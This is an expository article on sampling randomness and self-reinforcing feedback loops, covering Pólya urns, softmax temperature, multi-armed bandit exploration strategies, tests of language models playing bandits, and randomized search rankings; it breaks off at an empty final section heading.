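# Sampling randomness as a brake on self-reinforcing loops in learned systems

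## What is a self-reinforcing loop, and when can random choice stop it?

A self-reinforcing loop occurs when choosing an option makes a system more likely to choose it again. Such loops arise in learned systems, meaning programs that set their behaviour from data, whenever the data come from the system's own earlier choices. Each choice leaves a record that changes the system and so affects its next choice. A recommender that learns from clicks works this way, as does a language model, which picks each new word based partly on the words it has already written.

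Suppose a recipe site has two equally good pancake recipes, A and B, and room for one at the top of the page. On the first morning, a few more visitors happen to click on A than on B. The ranking program treats clicks as a sign of quality and starts to put A on top more often, so more people see A and click on it. After some months A has nearly all the clicks, and an engineer can't tell from the log that B was just as good. This is lock-in, a state in which one option dominates, whether or not it is the best, and the system's own operation no longer changes that. The same problem affects more serious decisions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models police patrols with an urn of the kind described below, points out that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only about the people the employer hired.

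An obvious remedy is to make some of the choices at random. If the site shows B on a random tenth of visits, B keeps collecting clicks. This may stop the loop, slow it down, or only change where it ends, depending on how the program converts its records into choices. That dependence is easiest to see in a toy model with coloured balls.

### Policies, temperature and entropy

A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which a system picks its next action or (in a language model) its next token, a word or piece of a word. Many learned systems arrive at a policy in two steps. They give every option a score, which goes by the name of logit when a neural network produces it, and then a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores s_1, s_2 and so on, option i gets the probability

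p_i = exp(s_i/T) / [exp(s_1/T) + exp(s_2/T) + ...]

The divisor T is the temperature. At a given temperature, the odds of one option against another depend only on the difference between their scores, and equal exp(difference/T). A one-point lead therefore gives odds of 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. Raising T evens out the probabilities, while lowering it toward zero makes the softmax approach greedy choice, which always takes the option with the highest current score.

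Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is

H = −(p_1 log2 p_1 + p_2 log2 p_2 + ...)

which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. For three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, the formulas give:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.47 |
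| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.64 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Exploration means choosing an option that does not currently look best, to learn about it. It can be random, as when the recipe site shows B on a tenth of visits, or directed, as when a program tries whichever option it has tried least. A softmax at any temperature above zero will sometimes pick low-scoring options, but whether the system learns anything from those picks depends on what goes into the record.

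### An urn that copies its own past

Pólya's urn starts with one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end. Each draw stands for a choice, the new ball for the record it leaves, and the share of red balls, x, for what the system has learned so far. Neither colour is better than the other. The mathematician George Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

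The share x settles at a random value, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To see why, consider n draws. Any particular sequence with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, whatever the order of the colours, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. The product is 1/(n+1), so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. Most people's first guess is that x ends up near one half or that one colour takes over. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general theorem for any starting balls and remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept the random limit. Researchers in several fields have rediscovered it, and economists call it lock-in. Here, lock-in has a stricter sense that covers only the lopsided endings, and about one run in ten ends with one colour above 95%.

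The early draws almost entirely determine the urn's final share of red balls. When the urn holds N balls and a share x of them are red, the standard deviation of the final share around x is the square root of x(1−x)/(N+1). An urn with 60 red balls out of 100 will therefore typically end within about five percentage points of 60%, and one with 6,000 out of 10,000 within half a point.

Every draw from this urn is random, but the randomness does not restore the balance, because sampling in proportion to past choices reproduces any existing imbalance. The advice to "add randomness" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the distribution to sample from.

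### Tossing a coin on some of the draws

Let f(x), called the urn function, be the probability that the next ball is red when the share of red is x. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that if the urn function is continuous, the share always converges to a point where f(x) = x. Provided f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share can converge to such a point if the slope of f there is below 1, but not if it is above 1. When the slope is below 1, one extra percentage point of red in the urn produces less than one extra point of red among the new balls, so the new balls dilute the surplus. When the slope is above 1, they add to it. Pólya's urn has f(x) = x everywhere, so its slope is exactly 1 and the share can converge to any value.

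Now let a fair coin decide the colour of the new ball on a fraction e of the draws. The urn function becomes

f(x) = (1 − e)x + e/2

which crosses the diagonal only at one half, with slope 1 − e. Any coin at all, however rarely somebody tosses it, brings the urn back to an even mix in the end.

The gap closes slowly when e is small. If red is ahead by a gap g = x − 1/2, the next ball is red with probability 1/2 + (1 − e)g. It is one of n balls, so it changes the gap by −eg/n on average. These changes add up to a gap that shrinks as n^(−e). *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) has the same result for every straight-line urn function with slope b below 1, where the gap shrinks as n^(−(1 − b)). For e = 0.1, the gap at step 10,000 is still 63% of what it was at step 100. Halving the gap takes 2^(1/e) times as many draws, which is a factor of 1,024 for e = 0.1, about 10 for e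 = 0.3, and about 10^30 for e = 0.01. The lead measured in balls keeps growing even as the gap shrinks. An urn with 60 red and 40 black balls has a red lead of 20. On the average path, that lead reaches about 1,260 by the ten-thousandth ball, although the red share has dropped to 56%.

Convergence can be even slower in Friedman's urn, an older relative of this one, where each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. The share still returns to one half, against most people's intuition, but the exponent is 2/1001, so the number of draws must grow more than 10^150-fold before a lead halves, which is too slow to matter in practice. Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs Pólya*, proved that an urn also goes to one half if it follows Friedman's rule on any positive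 fraction of steps and Pólya's on the rest. They simulated a 5% fraction with one ball of each colour added on the Friedman steps, first for 2,000 draws and then for 20 million, and found the shares gathering around one half "although very slowly". By the calculation above, those ten thousand times as many draws narrow the spread to roughly two fifths of its former width.

The slowness comes from the old balls, not the coin, because every old ball counts as much as the newest one. If each draw instead had a fixed weight of 1% in a running average, the same coin with e = 0.1 would halve a lead in about 700 draws, however long the system had been running. But chance would then keep moving the share indefinitely, by about eleven percentage points in either direction.

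### Always following the majority

A ranking program often favours the leader more strongly than an urn that copies shares, and may simply put the most-clicked recipe on top. Suppose the urn also favours the leader this way, so that each new ball takes the majority colour, except on a fraction e of draws, when a fair coin decides. The coin also decides whenever the colours are tied. This rule resembles epsilon-greedy, a popular exploration scheme that takes the best-looking option except on a small random fraction of occasions, though in the urn "best-looking" means only "most chosen so far".

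The urn function is now a step function, equal to 1 − e/2 when red is ahead and e/2 when red is behind. For e = 0.1, the share of red can settle only at 95% or 5%.

A run of lucky coin tosses could in principle carry the urn from one locked state to the other. When red leads, each draw lengthens the lead by one ball with probability 0.95 and shortens it by one with probability 0.05. By the standard gambler's ruin calculation, the chance that a lead of d balls ever falls back to a tie is (0.05/0.95)^d, or (1/19)^d. This is about 5% for a lead of one ball and 1 in 6,859 for a lead of three. Since the lead grows by 0.9 balls per draw on average, the chance of escape soon becomes negligible. More noise lowers the leading color's long-run share (with e = 0.5 the resting places lie at 75% and 25%), but the two locked states remain unless every draw is a coin toss. Similarly, a recipe site that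 shows B on a few random visits limits A's share but leaves A locked in. Those visits could still be valuable if the site used them to measure how well people like B, but the urn model doesn't include this because it only counts balls.

Random choice is somewhat better at stopping the loop when it favours the better option. If red is better, a visitor choosing freely picks it with probability q greater than one half. *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn* (Nakayama and Mori, 2020) describes this version, and its threshold implies that a lead for black can persist as long as e, the share of draws that are free choices, is below 1/(2q). With q = 0.6, free choices must make up more than 83% of all draws to prevent a lasting lead for black. Even if every free choice went to red, they would have to make up more than half.

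Many real responses to popularity fall between copying the existing shares and always following the majority. Pemantle gives the example of an urn from which someone draws three balls with replacement, then adds a ball of the majority colour. The urn function, 3x² − 2x³, has a slope of 1.5 at the even mix, which is therefore unstable, and the urn ends up all red or all black. In Franchini's version, people consult three earlier choices, follow the majority with probability p, and otherwise go against it. The even mix becomes stable once p drops below 5/6. Going against the majority one time in six is equivalent to tossing a coin one time in three and following the majority the rest of the time.

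That one third is a special case of a simple rule. Tossing a coin on a fraction e of draws multiplies the slope of the urn function by 1 − e. If the slope at the even mix was s, the even mix becomes stable when

e > 1 − 1/s

The amount of exploration needed to break a loop depends on how sharply the system responds to small leads (the slope s), so a figure such as "10% exploration" means little unless s is also given. For the copying urn, s is 1 and any nonzero amount of random choice is enough. For the majority of three, the exploration rate e must exceed one third. For strict majority rule, s is infinite and e would have to be 1.

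### Softmax on shares, and a threshold temperature

A softmax spreads its randomness differently from a coin. It gives the trailing option a better chance when the scores are close and a worse one when they are far apart. Take the shares themselves as scores, x for red and 1 − x for black. The difference is 2x − 1, and the next ball is red with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T))

At the even mix, this curve has slope 1/(2T). The even mix is therefore stable above a threshold temperature of T = 1/2 and unstable below it. Below the threshold, two locked states appear, one on each side of the even mix, and they move apart quickly as the temperature falls. The table shows an urn that has a 60-to-40 lead at step 100 and follows the average path from there.

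| Temperature | Slope at even mix | Long-run shares | Lead left at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 50 / 50 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 / 50 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 86 / 14 | grows |
| 0.25 | 2 | 98 / 2 | grows |

Lowering the temperature slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, changes the urn from one where a lead eventually disappears to one that settles near 86 to 14. The threshold of 1/2 applies to two options whose scores are shares between 0 and 1. With scores on another scale, the threshold would be different.

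Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, study the same urn in physicists' notation. They write the response with a hyperbolic tangent and a coupling strength J = 1/(2T), so their threshold J = 1 is the threshold T = 1/2. They compared urns whose first ball was red with urns whose first ball was blue, and asked how much the chance of drawing red still differed t draws later. At temperatures above the threshold, the difference shrinks to zero as t^(slope − 1). At the threshold it also shrinks to zero, but very slowly, as one over the square root of the logarithm of t. Below the threshold it does not shrink to zero, so the colour of the first ball permanently changes the odds.

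The two regimes differ sharply in theory but are hard to distinguish by observation. Nakayama and Mori calculated how much influence the first draw still had after a million draws, for a closely related urn on both sides of its threshold. No transition was visible near the threshold, and they needed a scaling argument to reveal it. Someone who watched a real system make a million choices in this region could not tell whether its favourite would fade or stay.

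A real difference in quality shifts the threshold. Mori and Hisakado include a term that favours red regardless of the shares. In one of their cases, converted to temperatures, red's score carries a fixed bonus of about 0.26, and the state with black on top exists only below about T = 0.26, instead of below 0.5. When that state first appears, it is already at about 15% red, far from the even mix, so a small reduction in temperature can make a very bad outcome possible. Whether a given urn ends up in that state still depends on its early draws.

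### Softmax on counts

Random choice no longer prevents lock-in at any finite temperature if the softmax uses the raw numbers of balls as scores instead of the shares. If red leads black by d balls, the next ball is red with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). The lock-in is also stronger than before, because the losing colour eventually stops coming up altogether.

To see why, add up the loser's chances. With red ahead by d, the probability that the next ball is black is below exp(−d/T). If it comes up red, the lead is d + 1, and black's next chance is below exp(−(d+1)/T), and so on. These numbers form a geometric series, and their sum is

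exp(−d/T) / (1 − exp(−1/T))

which is finite for every T. The chance that black ever appears again is no larger than this sum. At T = 10, for instance, a lead of 50 balls leaves black with at most a 7% chance of ever coming up again. Since one colour or the other is bound to reach a lead of that size sooner or later, and will do so again if the first such lead fails to hold, the urn locks with certainty. The coin-tossing urns escape this fate because the trailing colour there has a chance of at least e/2 on every draw. A fixed chance, repeated without end, adds up to infinity.

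A higher temperature T delays the loop but doesn't prevent it. The draws are close to fair while the lead is small compared with T. By a rough estimate, the lead takes about T × ln T draws to reach T, at which point the softmax is clearly lopsided. That is about 20 draws at T = 10 and 7,000 at T = 1,000.

The general criterion goes back to the statistician Herman Rubin. It applies to an urn in which a colour with k balls has weight F(k) and colours are drawn in proportion to their weights. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) states that, with probability one, one colour takes all but finitely many of the draws exactly when the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + ... is finite for at least one colour. Otherwise this never happens. Rubin's argument replaces the urn with independent clocks, one for each colour. A colour with k balls waits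 a random time, 1/F(k) on average, before it gains the next one, and the order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the order of colours drawn from the urn. If a colour's average waits have a finite sum, its clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. The first colour to reach that point takes all but finitely many of the draws, because every other colour has gained only finitely many balls by then. A softmax on counts has F(k) = exp(k/T), so the sum is finite at any temperature T.

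When weights grow this fast, the winner is decided early. Gottfried and Grosskinsky work out a case at T = 1 in which three options start with six, four and four balls. The probability that the leader takes every later draw lies between 65% and 71%. They also show that in an urn that starts with many balls, the winner depends on the starting shares, even if one colour's weight is a fixed multiple of another's, which makes it more attractive at equal numbers. Updating in batches does not stop the loop either. *Vertex reinforced branching random walks and generalized time-dependent Polya urns* (2026) extends Rubin's criterion to urns that gain several balls at each step, as long as the number per step stays bounded.

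Shares and counts contain much the same information, but only shares leave room for a safe temperature, because the differences between them are bounded. Shares never differ by more than 1, so a fixed amount of noise can offset the difference. Differences in counts grow without limit and eventually far exceed any fixed amount of noise. Logarithms of counts are a middle case. A softmax on them gives a colour with k balls the weight k^(1/T), so the results that Gottfried and Grosskinsky collect for such power laws apply directly. Above T = 1 the urn returns to an even mix, at T = 1 it is Pólya's urn with its random ending, and below T = 1 all but finitely many draws are of one colour.

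By the same reasoning, the softmax on counts can avoid locking if the temperature rises in proportion to the number of balls, T = cn. The difference in counts divided by cn is the difference in shares divided by c, so the urn behaves like the softmax on shares and is safe from locking for c above 1/2. If the temperature rises only as the square root of n, the counts grow faster than the temperature and the urn still locks. A recipe site that ranks by share of clicks can set a high enough temperature once, whereas one that ranks by total clicks would have to keep raising it for as long as people keep clicking.

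## How much exploration keeps a bandit learner from getting stuck?

The urn models only tracked how often each option was chosen, but most learned systems also record how well each choice turned out. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A learner has K options, called arms, and makes n choices, one after another. Each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know, and after each choice the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks.

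Regret is the reward that a learner loses, on average, by not choosing the best arm every time. If arm i pays Δ_i less per round than the best arm, and the learner chooses it N_i times on average, then

R_n = Δ_1 N_1 + Δ_2 N_2 + ... + Δ_K N_K

If a learner locks in on a worse arm, its regret grows linearly, in proportion to n, because it keeps losing reward at a constant rate. Lock-in on the best arm adds no regret.

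### One unlucky try

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gives nothing on its first try and B gives 1. A's average is then 0, while B's stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the learner never returns to A. It then gets an average of 0.1 less per round than it would from A. Averaged over all possible starts, the greedy learner therefore loses at least 0.02 per round.

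In this loop, unlike the urn's, choosing B moves B's score towards its true value of 0.5 instead of pushing it up. But A's score can't change while the learner keeps choosing B. The learner corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps choosing that arm and getting lower-than-expected results, but an estimate that is too low keeps it from choosing the arm and collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

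More data at the start makes the failure rarer, but even after 100 tries of each arm, B is ahead about 7% of the time, and some of those runs never recover. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results on such failures. It was motivated by online reviews, where customers who each buy the best-reviewed product are jointly running the greedy algorithm. According to a summary in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), failures remain substantially likely even when the algorithm starts with many samples, and modest optimism or pessimism among the customers does not prevent them.

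### A share of random choices

In the majority urn, random choices on a fraction e of draws left both locked states in place. In a bandit, the same scheme, called epsilon-greedy, lets the learner escape because each random try of A gives it new information about A. With e = 0.1, A gets 5% of the rounds after the unlucky start. It needs ten tries, on average, before its mean observed reward exceeds 0.5, so the learner typically recovers after about 200 rounds. B then keeps getting 5% of the rounds forever, which adds 0.005 to regret per round. Regret therefore still grows linearly, but at a quarter of greedy's minimum rate.

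An obvious improvement is to shrink the random share over time, but not too fast. If the share in round t is 1/t², the learner makes fewer than one random choice, on average, in all the rounds after the first two, so the unlucky start is again permanent in most cases. With a share of 1/t, the random choices add up without limit, so A always gets another chance eventually. But they add up to only about 13 in the first million rounds, and half of those go to B. A would take about a billion rounds to get the ten tries it needs.

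A share of c/t with a larger constant c does much better. By a standard bound on sampling error, c should be at least about 4/Δ², which is 400 for a gap Δ of 0.1. The learner then chooses at random for the first 400 rounds and less and less often afterwards. Its random choices lose about 84 units of reward over 10,000 rounds and 176 over a million. A fixed share of 10% loses less over 10,000 rounds, about 50, but far more over a million, about 5,000. The larger problem is that the right c depends on the gap, which the learner does not know.

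A learner has to keep exploring forever. A theorem of Lai and Robbins implies that if a learner does well on every bandit problem, its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, n. For the two arms here, that works out to about 680 tries of B in a million rounds, and a regret of 68.

### Why cooling a softmax fails

Boltzmann exploration applies a softmax to the average rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages stay in that range too, like the urn's shares, and every arm keeps some minimum chance of being chosen at any fixed temperature above zero. But that chance can be very small. The table gives B's share of the rounds once both averages are correct. It also gives the average wait before A is tried again after the unlucky start, when A's average is 0 and B's has settled at 0.5.

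| Temperature | B's share with correct averages | Wait for A after the unlucky start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 4 rounds |
| 0.1 | 27% | 149 rounds |
| 0.05 | 12% | 22,000 rounds |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 72 billion rounds |

A temperature low enough to waste few rounds is thus too low to correct a mistake. Practitioners often start with a high temperature and lower it over time, but *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no schedule that only lowers the temperature gives near-optimal regret across problems. Even if the learner knew both arms' averages exactly, the temperature would have to fall at least as fast as Δ/ln t, where Δ is the gap between the averages and t is the round, or the softmax would choose the worse arm too often. But if the temperature stays below 1/(2 ln t) from the start, regret is linear on at least one two-arm problem.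 With a gap of 0.1, the temperature must fall to about 0.011 by round 10,000 to meet the first condition, but a schedule that is always below the second bound, which is 0.054 at that round, is unsafe.

In a problem Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the better arm gives either 1 or 0. If the better arm's first rewards are all 0, its chance of being chosen in round t is below exp(−0.5/T), where T is the temperature in that round. When the temperature falls fast enough, these chances have a finite sum, as in the softmax on counts, so the better arm may never be chosen again. They conclude that ordinary Boltzmann exploration is no more effective than epsilon-greedy.

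The flaw is that the learner uses one temperature for all arms, even though it has much more evidence about some than others. One workaround is to hold the temperature at 1 for a long first stretch before lowering it, but the right length depends on the gap between the arms' average rewards and on the number of rounds, n. For arms A and B and a run of a million rounds, the formula for this length gives about 120,000 rounds in which the learner chooses nearly evenly between them.

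Their better repair uses the fact that a softmax choice is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise to every score and taking the highest total, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give each arm its own noise level, proportional to one over the square root of the number of times it has been tried. After the unlucky start, A has had one try and keeps its full noise, so it comes up again within a few rounds. After 10,000 tries, B's noise is a hundredth of that size. Regret then grows no faster than K(ln n)²/Δ, and the learner doesn't need to know the gap or n. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) makes regret grow slightly more slowly with n by inserting phases of pure exploration between the softmax phases.

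### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, also makes the randomness depend on the evidence. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate, draws one rate from each, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. If the learner starts with uniform beliefs, A has a 1 in 6 chance of being chosen next after the unlucky start. Once B's average has settled at 0.5, that chance is 1 in 4 per round until A gets its second try.

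*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how Thompson sampling divides its tries among three arms. The learner has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of the first arm, 400 in 1,000 of the second, and 2 in 5 of the third. The second and third arms have the same average, but the second is almost certainly not the best, while the third might be. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would divide its random choices evenly, wasting as many on the second arm as it used on the third.

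Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms do without randomness. They give each arm its average plus a bonus for being little tried, and take the highest total. In the version that Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, use, the score of arm i in round t is

average_i + √(2 ln(1 + t ln²t) / N_i)

where N_i now counts the tries so far. After the unlucky start, the two scores in round 3 are 1.75 for A and 2.75 for B, so B gets the next try. But B's bonus shrinks with each try, and A's grows slowly with t. The learner returns to A in round 6 at the latest, even if B pays every single time. In general the bonus of a neglected arm grows without limit, so no arm can stay neglected for ever. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents epsilon-greedy as the simplest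 remedy for greedy failure and UCB as the one that attains the optimal regret.

Randomness and exploration are therefore different. Pólya's urn is random at every draw but never learns which colour is better. UCB can't lock in, even though it uses no randomness. A bandit learner gets unstuck by following a rule that keeps returning it to poorly known arms, and random choice is one crude way to do this.

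The difference in regret can be large. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, simulated 50,000 rounds with 20 arms whose average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mean regret was 1,056 for greedy choice, 604 for a softmax that cools over time, and 102 for Thompson sampling. The softmax, which randomizes without accounting for uncertainty, cut greedy's regret by less than half, while Thompson sampling, which bases its randomness on uncertainty, cut it by about 90%.

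### When greedy choice does well

Exploration has drawbacks that regret doesn't measure. A patient or customer who gets the experimental option takes a risk mainly for the benefit of later patients or customers, and a shop can't force people to try unreviewed products. It is therefore useful to know when a learner can do without exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when greedy choice succeeds if the learner knows in advance a finite set of possible reward patterns.

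Their condition is that the true average of every worse arm must be enough, by itself, to show that the arm is not the best. Suppose A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.5, and the learner is given only that the two averages add up to 1.1. If it keeps playing B, its estimate for B approaches 0.5, which implies that A averages 0.6, so it switches. Without the sum, B could still average 0.5 while A averages only 0.3. Slivkins and colleagues call this alternative a decoy, meaning a reward pattern that gives the arm being played its true average but makes that arm the best. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample per arm, greedy choice has a positive probability of staying on the decoy's arm forever. That probability may be very small, since their general lower bound shrinks exponentially as the possible patterns become harder to tell apart.

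Few realistic problems meet the condition. Greedy choice fails in almost all instances where rewards are a linear function of an arm's features, or merely vary smoothly from arm to arm. Problems that do meet the condition are so easy that any sensible algorithm succeeds on them.

Seeing some context before each choice, such as a visitor's location, can keep a learner from getting stuck. If contexts vary enough and rewards depend on them linearly, different arms look best for different visitors, so the learner gathers data on every arm without deliberate exploration. This can fail when contexts vary in only a few dimensions, and it fails for almost all instances when rewards are assumed only to be smooth. Recommenders, many of which use bandit algorithms, have varied visitors, but their rewards may not depend linearly on context.

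Greedy choice also works well when there are very many arms, with a threshold of about √n arms according to Bayati and colleagues. When good arms are common, a greedy learner that abandons one after bad luck soon finds another, while standard UCB spends too long checking arms that hardly differ. In Overman and Bayati's simulations, greedy choice and the cooling softmax caught up with Thompson sampling at around 100 arms in 50,000 rounds, and eventually moved slightly ahead. The advantage depends on having plenty of near-best arms. When they made such arms scarce, greedy regret in 5,000 rounds rose about ninefold with 50 arms, from 43 to 389, but only about 2.3-fold with 400 arms, from 266 to 613. They suggest a loose analogy with language models trained on checkable answers, where a model that already finds correct answers fairly often is like a learner with many good arms.

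Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, go further and recommend the greedy rule for many practical problems with numerous arms, especially over short runs. That is reasonable if only reward matters, but the greedy learner still locks in on an arm, even if that arm is nearly as good as the best. If a recipe site also cares whether equally good recipes get seen, low regret isn't enough.

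### Language models as bandit players

A language model can play a bandit if the prompt describes the arms and lists past choices and rewards. The model's weights do not change, so any learning has to come from the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. They counted "suffix failures", runs in which the player never chose the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds. The greedy algorithm had suffix failures in 48% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

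GPT-4 with a basic prompt failed in 50% of runs at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1. Asking GPT-4 for a probability distribution over the arms and sampling from it eliminated suffix failures, but the model kept spreading its choices almost evenly and never settled on the better arm. The only setup that worked on this problem used temperature 0 and combined a hint to explore, a table of each arm's average, and a strong request to reason step by step.

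These models are long out of date, but newer tests found similar behavior. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models over 50 rounds with ten arms. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds. Much like an urn that copies its own past draws, the smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its prompt, regardless of that arm's rewards. It did so in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest model.

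When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to carry out UCB step by step, it identified the right arm in 87% of its written calculations, so ignorance of the method was not the main problem. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the best-looking arm among those already tried 58% of the time and the arm UCB called for only 21% of the time. Making the models try every arm once at the start helped most, and brought the largest close to UCB. Reinforcement learning also helped, particularly with a bonus for untried arms, which raised the smallest model's coverage from about 50% to 70%. Both remedies steer the model toward untried arms instead of adding randomness. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), longer reasoning also increased directed exploration, bringing it to human levels when the arms' payoffs stayed fixed but not when they changed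 over time.

The clearest test of temperature is in *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), where Llama 3.1 8B played 500 rounds, 20 times at each setting.

| Player | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama, cooling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 37.2 |
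| Greedy algorithm | 47% | 48.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 23% | 45.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 17.6 |

Sampling randomness had almost no effect at temperatures up to 1. At 1.5 the lock-in disappeared, and the model beat both the greedy algorithm and epsilon-greedy. Gurjar and colleagues stress that high temperature can also produce invalid answers and stop the model from sticking with the best arm once it finds it. Those drawbacks are real, but the higher temperature clearly helped on this task. Their own method, in which the model lists several different actions and a softmax picks among whole actions, helped more, with a regret of 28.7.

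Their explanation is that temperature acts on tokens, while exploration needs different actions. A hotter model may phrase the same action in new words, or produce something that is not an action. Even with one-token answers, the temperature setting may have little effect if the model's scores for the arms are far apart. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for a single letter per choice, over 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four settings. With two equally good arms and temperature 0, each model chose one arm at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. Even at sampling temperatures of 1 or 2, fitting a softmax learning model to the choices gave an effective temperature over the arms of about 0.2, the lowest value the fit allowed, in most runs.

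The exception was Gemini at temperature 2 when one arm was clearly better. Its choices became erratic, while another model's stayed rigid at the same temperature. Gemini chose the better arm 65% of the time, down from 98% at temperature 0, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50 per run. Wang and colleagues blame invalid outputs, but these made up only about 2% of answers and could account for at most two of the 24 lost rewards. Most of the loss must have come from valid but poor choices.

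Sometimes a model settles on an arm before it has any data. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested language models on three arms that paid fixed amounts without noise, so one try of each was enough to find the best. When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB, with a regret of 0.16 against 0.15 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the worst arm. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 0.79. OLMo 3.1 reached 1.00 in a version about recommending clothes. Such rank labels mostly didn't mislead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had regrets of 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret reached 0.56 in the clothing version when the items' descriptions were misleading. The models explored far more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward to make them all negative, although this doesn't change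 which arm is best.

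## Does exploration slow the narrowing of recommendations?

In a bandit problem, an arm's average reward stays the same however often the learner plays it. Recommenders face a harder problem because people's tastes change. Someone who watches a few chess videos may come to like chess, and then two loops run at once. In the first, the system learns only from the items it showed, so it keeps showing what it already predicts people will click on. In the second, a person's taste shifts in response to what the system shows them. Exploration can break the first loop, much as it does in a bandit, but it is less effective against the second and can even speed it up.

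### Random results in a popularity ranking

Mixing random items into a ranking is an older idea than today's recommenders. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) applied it to search engines, which favoured pages that were already popular. In logs from the search engine AltaVista, visits were proportional to a result's rank to the power −3/2. At that rate, the first of 10,000 results gets about 39% of the visits and the top ten get 77%. In the paper's standard simulation, users make 1,000 visits a day in total, so the page in last place can expect one visit every seven years. Pages last a year and a half on average, so a good page that starts near the bottom will probably disappear before anyone finds out that it is good.

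Their remedy shuffles the pages that no monitored user has visited yet and mixes them into the results. Each position is filled from the shuffled pages with probability r, and otherwise from the ordinary ranking. After simulating many settings, they recommended r = 10%, perhaps leaving the top result unchanged. Giving every page the same chance of promotion worked less well because it used some of the limited random slots for pages that users already knew. Thompson sampling has a similar advantage over epsilon-greedy in bandit problems.

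They also ran a live test on a site with 1,000 jokes and quotations, which 962 volunteers used over 45 days. One group saw the items ranked by their "funny" votes. The other saw the same kind of ranking, except that items nobody had viewed yet appeared in random order from position 21 onwards. In the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group. This is encouraging, but the test compared only two groups, each run once, and the Music Lab experiment on song downloads found that identical copies of a site can end up with different favourites.

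### Retraining on the system's own recommendations

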